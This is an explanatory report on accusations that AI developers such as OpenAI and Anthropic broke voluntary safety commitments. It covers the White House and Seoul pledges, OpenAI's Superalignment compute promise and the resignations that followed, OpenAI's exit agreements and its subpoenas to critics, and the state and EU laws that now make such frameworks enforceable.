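# What followed when AI developers were accused of breaking safety commitments

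## What developers promised and who could act on a breach

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities, publish the results and hold back models they could not make safe. Some also promised to devote computing power to safety research or to put a public mission before profit. Most of these promises were voluntary commitments, meaning that no law required them when the companies made them. From 2024 onwards, former employees, journalists, campaign groups and legislators accused several developers of falling short, and the companies dispute most of the accusations. The consequences of an accusation depended a good deal on how the company had worded its promise and whether anyone had the legal power to act on it.

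### The promises

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight commitments. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, describes the commitments as non-binding. Eight more companies signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

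The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the commitments. Signatories commit to "internal and external red-teaming", which means having people attack a system to find its faults, in areas that include biological, chemical and cyber risks. They agree to protect unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that a thief could copy and run. They also agree to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering safety tests and the model's significant limitations.

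The words "within scope" narrow that last promise considerably. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. The text doesn't specify whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means the day of release, a company would owe a report only for a model more powerful than any other at the time. The text also sets no deadline, so a company that published its report some weeks after launch could argue that it had kept its promise. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes another gap, which is that companies promised to red-team their models but didn't commit to any rule for how the results would affect release.

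The document sets no penalty for a breach, names nobody to judge whether a company has complied, and offers no procedure for complaints. The closest provision is the fourth commitment, under which companies reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems, but it does not cover reports that a company has broken its promises. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The administration called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, is more favourable, crediting the pledges with "some measure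 of accountability" while binding rules were being developed.

The second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from the AI summit that South Korea and the UK hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed these Seoul commitments. They included xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments, and companies from France, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

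*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), kept in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, restates most of the White House list and goes further. Signatories undertake to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. They agree to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain what they will do when a model reaches one. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

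That is a much stronger promise than anything from 2023, and it came with a date. But the company makes every judgement itself, and it may continue development if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The heading on accountability covers only "internal accountability and governance frameworks". Companies may withhold commercially sensitive details, and they are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check whether they follow their frameworks. Here too there is no penalty, adjudicator or complaint procedure.

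A safety framework is a published plan in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of ability requires. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, both before the Seoul summit. A framework is usually far more specific than an international pledge, which makes a breach easier to identify, but it is the company's own document and the company can rewrite it.

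A model card is a document, released with a model, that reports the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some companies call a longer version a system card. The card is often the only evidence outsiders have that the developer ran the tests in its framework, so a card that is late or lacks detail can itself prompt a complaint.

Developers also made promises in their founding documents. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the stated purpose of developing AI for the public's benefit, and its 2018 Charter includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares.

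### Who could act, and with what powers

Many people can accuse a company of breaking a promise. Only a court or a regulator can impose a formal penalty, meaning a fine, a damages award, an injunction or a binding order. Criticism is not a formal penalty, and neither is an open investigation, however expensive it may be to answer. The powers differ widely:

| Who | What they can compel | What can follow |
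|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Nothing | Publicity |
| Current and former staff | Nothing | Disclosure, with legal protection in some cases |
| Watchdog groups | Nothing | Complaints to an authority that does have powers |
| Individual legislators | Nothing; a company may ignore a letter | Public pressure, draft laws |
| Legislative committees with subpoena power | Documents and testimony | Contempt proceedings for refusal, new laws |
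| Private litigants | Documents and sworn testimony, if the suit survives its early stages | Damages, an injunction |
| State attorneys general | Documents and answers, by investigative subpoena | Lawsuits for civil penalties or an injunction, settlements |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, testimony, written reports | Binding orders, and fines mainly for breaking them |
| Securities regulators | Documents and testimony | Fines, repayment of gains, bans on company directors |
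| European Commission | Information, access to models | Corrective measures, fines |

Staff are often the only people who know whether a test took place. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, forbids developers to retaliate against some of them. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the new protection applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers what they tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power over the matter, but not what they tell a newspaper. Other employees must rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

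In the US Congress, a committee's chair or majority normally controls its subpoenas, so a senator from the minority party can write to a company and publish the letter but can do little if the reply is evasive. A committee can use a subpoena to obtain facts, but it cannot fine a company for breaking a promise.

A private plaintiff in the US generally has to show an injury of their own. A member of the public who merely relied on a company to be careful will struggle to do so, but a bereaved family, a business partner or an investor has a better chance.

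State attorneys general, the states' chief law officers, have the broadest mix of powers. They enforce consumer-protection law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and they supervise charities, which matters for a developer with a non-profit parent. They can use investigative subpoenas to demand documents before anyone has found wrongdoing. The FTC enforces a similar ban on deception nationally, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must first obtain an order, and the company faces fines if it then breaks that order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission protects investors, so it can act on a false safety claim only if the claim mattered to people buying or selling the company's securities, including those sold in private funding rounds.

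The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act but has no authority over the White House or Seoul pledges themselves. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and AI agents, and further duties on providers of the most advanced ones. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its AI Office also runs two reporting channels, which the 2023 and 2024 pledges lacked. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool for individuals and businesses to complain about AI systems the office supervises, and a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers.

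### How a voluntary statement becomes enforceable

A promise that no law required can still become legally enforceable. It may count as consumer deception if it was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affected their choice, and the FTC has long treated companies that break their own privacy policies this way. Investigators can check a statement that a company ran a certain test before release, but courts tend not to penalize vague boasts such as "we take safety seriously". A promise about the future is hard to call deceptive unless the company never meant to keep it or went on advertising it after dropping it. A promise may also be part of a contract, but normally only if somebody accepted it and gave something in return, which fits an employee, a customer or an investor better than the public at large. Where people gave money for a charitable purpose, the promise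 may create a charitable trust, a legal duty to use those assets only for that purpose, which the attorney general usually enforces. A legislature can also require a company by law to follow its own published framework.

Three US states have now taken this last course. California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and sets a civil penalty for those that do not. It defines large developers as companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same wording, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same maximum penalties and also requires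 a yearly independent audit. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The state can thus enforce the promise, but the company still writes most of it. A developer may loosen its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer with a strict framework therefore runs a greater legal risk than one with a vague framework, which creates an awkward incentive to be vague. However, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a serious argument that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

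### When binding duties began

In early December 2026 SB 53 and the EU's rules are in force, and the New York and Illinois acts are about to follow. The state laws may not last. A draft bill in the US Senate would override state AI laws while giving Washington the power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September. The main dates are these:

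- 2 August 2025: the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a year before the Commission could enforce them.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 took effect in California, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the European Commission confirmed, but enforcement over general-purpose models went ahead.
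- 1 January 2027: New York's RAISE Act takes effect. The original version would have started 90 days after becoming law; the governor signed the amendment with the later date on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce it on 17 November, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).
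- 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028: the Illinois act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on the first date, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From then large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, but the duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor start only in 2028.

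## OpenAI's computing pledge and the resignations that followed

None of these laws existed when OpenAI made a promise that some of its staff later said it had broken. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, posted on 5 July 2023, announced a new team to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. They hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years, and OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", over a period of four years.

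Compute means processing power, which AI developers get mostly from specialised chips called GPUs. Every team at a developer wants more of it, and alignment researchers need it to run large experiments. Leike was pleased with the promise at the time. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes him saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

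### What the 20% meant

The percentage applies only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of it. The announcement doesn't define "secured", which may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

The schedule is even vaguer. On one reading, OpenAI would set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips for alignment for four years. On another, it would give alignment a fifth of the computing those chips could do in one year, spread over four years, or about 5% a year. Alignment would get four times as much computing under the first reading as under the second. The wording would also allow OpenAI to provide very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

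OpenAI also promised the compute to a problem rather than to a particular team. In the announcement, it calls the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but says it expects "many teams to contribute", so work elsewhere in the company could count towards the 20%. Counting ordinary product safety would stretch the promise a long way, however, because OpenAI describes the new effort as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT.

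OpenAI did not promise to publish any figures, which left outsiders unable to check whether it kept the pledge. The four years also run until July 2027, so the company could argue that it has not yet missed the deadline.

### Refused requests and the end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. As a board member, Sutskever had voted the previous November to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, then publicly regretted it when the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever made no public complaint about safety when he left, but Leike wrote in posts on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

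Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had never kept the pledge. About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team received a share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and never got close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but the sources said that managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

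Five of the sources said the shortages got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, but another said they had plagued the team from the start. The first account is compatible with a falling-out between executives as the motive, while the second suggests that OpenAI never gave the pledge much weight.

The sources agreed on the main point, Leike had already complained in public about compute, and OpenAI passed up the chance to deny the finding. The finding is a little weaker because Kahn gives no exact share and one source said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Ten months into a pledge of 5% a year, the team would have been due only about 4% of the 2023 total, so a share far below 20% does not by itself prove a breach. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because they show managers withholding compute that the team said it needed.

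OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the work into its broader research. A reasonable argument for this change is that safety researchers in a separate group may have little influence on the models everyone else is building. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously but granted that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority.

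Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on X. They thanked him, wrote that "we need to keep elevating our safety work", and described an approach based more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. Kahn's account of the reply does not mention the 20%.

### Later departures and their reasons

Many people have left AI developers since then with a warning about safety, but few of them complained of a broken promise.

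Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) She testified in the 2026 trial over OpenAI's founding mission that the company had told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve the team. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI gave members the chance to find other jobs inside the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. Like Leike's colleagues, she lost her team, but OpenAI had not publicly pledged resources to hers.

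Others had lost confidence in their leaders or feared where the technology was heading. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left that November, wrote on X in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. Mrinank Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026. His farewell letter gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), but he wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

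Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted the most attention. Coxon, who worked on training models, not on safety, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and had previously worked at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

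Before Coxon left, Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). But Coxon did not claim to have caught the company breaking its word. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

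David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years there, during which he led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He was criticizing OpenAI's whole method, which the company has never hidden. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

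Some people resigned on principle over other issues. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 because of its plans for advertising. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its robotics team, resigned over the company's partnership with the Pentagon, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported.

Many safety staff have left without making a public accusation. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four who left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, and reports no safety complaint from any of them. Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, left in February 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted his promise to "continue to stay close as a friend of the team".

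Former xAI staff who spoke anonymously were far less friendly. One told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company, which Futurism's *Safety Last* repeated. Musk attributed the exits to a reorganisation that "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". The anonymous charge is serious, but it can't show why Ba or any other named person left.

Dismissals should be considered separately from resignations, because the employer chose them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The three disputed this in an open letter and warned of a "chilling" effect on employees (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open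 letter*, 2026).

### Resignation as a sanction

OpenAI lost people whose skills are hard to replace. Fortune (2024) reported in August that the staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The count is Kokotajlo's own, given after he left, and it includes people who hadn't announced any disagreement with the company. It suggests that OpenAI had trouble keeping these specialists, but it doesn't show how many left because of the compute pledge or whether good candidates turned down jobs there.

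When Robinson left, OpenAI lost a different kind of expertise. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, says he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw 12 launch safety reports. California now requires OpenAI to follow that framework, and Robinson probably knew better than anyone what the company had committed to in it.

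Some of those who left OpenAI joined or founded rival companies. Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024, and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who worked on alignment, followed in August. Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left in November 2024 and later joined Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Murati founded after she left OpenAI. Schulman moved there too in early 2025. Much of this expertise therefore stayed in the industry, which makes the departures less of a loss for anyone who cares more about safety research than about OpenAI. The risk of losing such people to rivals also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to treat them better, though evidently not a strong enough one to save the team.

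Investors did not seem to mind. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, five months after Leike's posts. By September 2026, according to Nolan, it was preparing to go public at a reported valuation above $1 trillion, and Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion.

Leaving sometimes cost employees money. Coxon told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as a pose, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Several of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing vested equity under the exit agreements that OpenAI then used. After Robinson's essay, 爱范儿 reported that some readers wanted anyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. That's a fair demand, although being rich doesn't make a former employee's criticism wrong.

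A resignation can also hurt through publicity, and Coxon's drew far more of it than Leike's. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed out that Amodei had just published a plan for pacing AI development that ruled out halting it, and concluded that the agreement had "changed nothing". Paddo wrote this only five days after the resignation, which is too early to judge a change of policy, but Amodei did not offer the temporary ban on improving models' capabilities that Coxon had suggested.

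The resignations did not get the compute back, and they may have made matters worse. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing inside OpenAI to argue successfully for the team's share of compute. OpenAI closed the team within days of his and Leike's departures, and the people with the strongest interest in the pledge no longer had a shared budget to defend.

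Altman returned to the 20% figure that summer, writing on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least that share of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. He presented this as the promise of July 2023, but it differed in two ways. It was no longer tied to the compute OpenAI had secured by that date, which could make the amount much larger. It also covered all safety work, including work on current products, which the original announcement had treated as separate. OpenAI could therefore meet the new promise without giving superintelligence alignment any more compute than before.

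## OpenAI's exit agreements and its subpoenas to critics

Kahn's sources had good reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' equity at risk if they criticised the company and barred them from revealing the terms. Few people outside OpenAI knew this until the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) on 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation.

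### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity held through a separate company. The units vested on a schedule, and employees at start-ups generally regard vested equity as theirs, like salary already received. Piper explained in a second report for Vox, published on 22 May, that equity often made up most of a person's expected pay. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could turn units into cash only when it arranged a sale, known as a tender offer.

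The agreements that granted the units required employees who left to sign a release of claims within 60 days or lose even their vested units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, and a new employee could easily have read the requirement that way.

Departing employees then received a much broader document, the 25-paragraph general release that OpenAI (2024) used and Vox published. Paragraph 14, the non-disparagement clause, forbids the employee to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The clause has no end date and no exception for true criticism. Under paragraph 10, the employee must "now and forever" keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser and immediate family, and is liable if one of them reveals the terms. Paragraph 11 allows OpenAI to take back the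 equity, and recover its legal costs, from anyone who breaks these promises.

Departing employees risked losing their equity immediately if they refused to sign the exit agreement, and they still risked losing it after signing if they spoke out. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was contractually barred from voicing them.

In return, the employee only got to keep units that had already vested. A contract normally requires each side to give something, so a court might have refused to enforce this one. OpenAI could have argued that the units had always depended on a release, but it's hard to read a lifelong ban on criticism into a condition about legal claims. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

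OpenAI also gave departing employees only seven days to sign the release before it lapsed, although the grant agreements allowed 60. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the documents, a company representative replied that they had to sign within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

Most people signed. One who refused and hired a lawyer received new papers that instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers if he didn't sign. Equity that its owner cannot sell is worth very little, so this would have let OpenAI punish a critic without cancelling any units.

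Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April, refused to sign its exit agreement. He risked losing vested equity worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). When Piper's first report appeared, Kokotajlo believed he had given up the equity.

### Apology and release

OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources took this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

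Altman apologised on X the next day. He wrote that the provision should never have been in any OpenAI document, that he had not known about it, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

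Piper's second report made this harder to believe. Kwon had signed a letter that spelled out the 60-day condition. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation documents that gave the holding company power to cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to decide who could sell in a tender offer. Chief executives sometimes sign legal papers they haven't read, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about the apparent contradiction.

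Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later wrote in a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025) that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was. Markov had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his claim.

OpenAI changed the agreements much faster than it addressed who had approved them. Altman and other executives met with staff on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, six days after Piper's first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released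 most former staff from it.

Some of the pressure on former employees remained. The release did not cover people whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price wherever they worked and that "we don't expect that to change", but did not give the commitment Piper wanted. OpenAI also did not announce that it would rewrite the incorporation documents, so the former employees Piper interviewed still worried that the company had other ways to retaliate.

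Staff had also promised to keep proprietary information secret, and the general release defines such information to include OpenAI's "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless but might still breach a contract by revealing the facts behind the accusation.

### The right-to-warn letter and the securities complaint

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about risks despite confidentiality agreements. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they feared were not illegal.

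Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. His only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that Microsoft had reportedly released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin but noted that confidentiality agreements might explain why. That explanation is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record on capable and safe systems.

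That same month, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, then wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July, and The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public. The complaint relied on an SEC rule that bars companies from hindering people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. According to the letter, OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities and to waive the money that the government pays successful whistleblowers, and the agreements' non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.

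The published exit papers support some of these charges better than others. In paragraph 5, former employees waive any right to "monetary or other recovery" from a government agency's case. But the same paragraph allows them to file charges with any federal agency and give it information, which weakens the claim that this document stopped them from reporting. Paragraph 12 strengthens that claim, because it requires the chief operating officer's written consent before an employee discloses proprietary information and has no exception of its own for regulators. The complaint also covered OpenAI's employment agreements, which may have been stricter. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that company policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

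The SEC has fined other companies for similar terms. The energy company Monolith Resources was fined $225,000 for separation agreements that barred employees from collecting whistleblower awards, and the investment firm D.E. Shaw was fined $10 million for confidentiality terms without an exception for SEC whistleblowers, according to Legal Dive. The SEC didn't need to show that either company had acted against anyone, so OpenAI could not have defended itself on the grounds that it had never cancelled any equity.

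Correcting the agreements might not have spared OpenAI a fine either. In May 2026 the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000 over a waiver very similar to OpenAI's, even though Foot Locker had cooperated and promptly changed its practice. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) noted that 148 people had signed, which suggests a fine of $1,000 per agreement. At that rate, a company with a thousand signed agreements would pay $1 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI, which was worth about $80 billion when Piper published her reports.

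Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the agency would not confirm to Legal Dive that it had received a complaint. The SEC does not appear to have since announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman on 1 August asking for the revised agreements.

Google, another AI developer, agreed in December 2023 to a $27 million settlement of a private lawsuit by employees who alleged that its confidentiality agreements blocked whistleblowing, according to The Washington Post. That is far more than OpenAI is known to have paid over its exit agreements.

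Anthropic's terms were milder. In mid-2024 an outside critic, citing private information, alleged that the company had asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that severance agreements had routinely included non-disparagement terms, but that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and was removing them. If that's right, Anthropic paid departing employees money they were not yet owed in return for not disparaging the company, which is common in American business, whereas OpenAI threatened to take back equity its employees had already earned.

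### The subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. It sent the subpoenas as part of a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought against the company over its founding mission. Either side in a US lawsuit can subpoena outsiders who may hold relevant evidence.

One was Encode, an AI policy group that had worked on California's SB 53 and filed a brief in the lawsuit supporting some of Musk's arguments. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that in early August OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. In the subpoena, OpenAI requested any documents about Musk's involvement in founding the group, according to a San Francisco Standard article quoted in *OpenAI #15* by the blogger thezvi. Encode answered that no such documents existed.

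The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, received a nearly identical subpoena. According to The Decoder, its founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote on X that OpenAI had demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. He added that he would have happily answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded the group.

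Johnston also said that when he tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer refused, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable, and that's another way of constraining speech," he told The Verge for *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025). A small nonprofit without insurance might have to drop a campaign to avoid a single lawsuit that a large company could afford to fight for years.

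OpenAI suspected that competitors were funding or coordinating its critics, and Gizmodo identified those competitors as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. Kwon described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding and said that having a sheriff deliver them was standard. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments about harmonising the bill with other standards.

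Part of this defence is reasonable. Encode had supported Musk in court on some points, and it was fair to ask whether he paid for its work. But OpenAI did not need a group's messages to legislators and reporters to find out who funded the group. Such a broad demand would also have revealed how OpenAI's critics planned their campaigns and which of the company's former employees were talking to them. The timing looked bad too, because the California legislature was still considering SB 53 when Encode received the subpoena. None of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but people who had talked to these groups in confidence had an obvious reason to be more careful.

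After Calvin described his experience on X in October, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote there that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so. He stayed at OpenAI until the summer of 2026.

A judge had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire the company, but said in August that the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was pursuing. (Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when the parties collect evidence.) By October, Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. No court is known to have ordered Encode or The Midas Project to comply in full, or to have penalised OpenAI for its subpoenas.

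OpenAI did not publicly withdraw the subpoenas or apologise for them, though it had done both for the exit agreements within a week. Kwon told the press in 2024 that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused, but in 2025 he defended its conduct. The exit agreements had angered employees OpenAI needed to keep, and it could calm them by giving up a threat it said it had never carried out. The nonprofits had no comparable leverage. OpenAI also had a plausible legal reason for at least some of its questions, and might have lost evidence against Musk by dropping them.

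### What the law now protects

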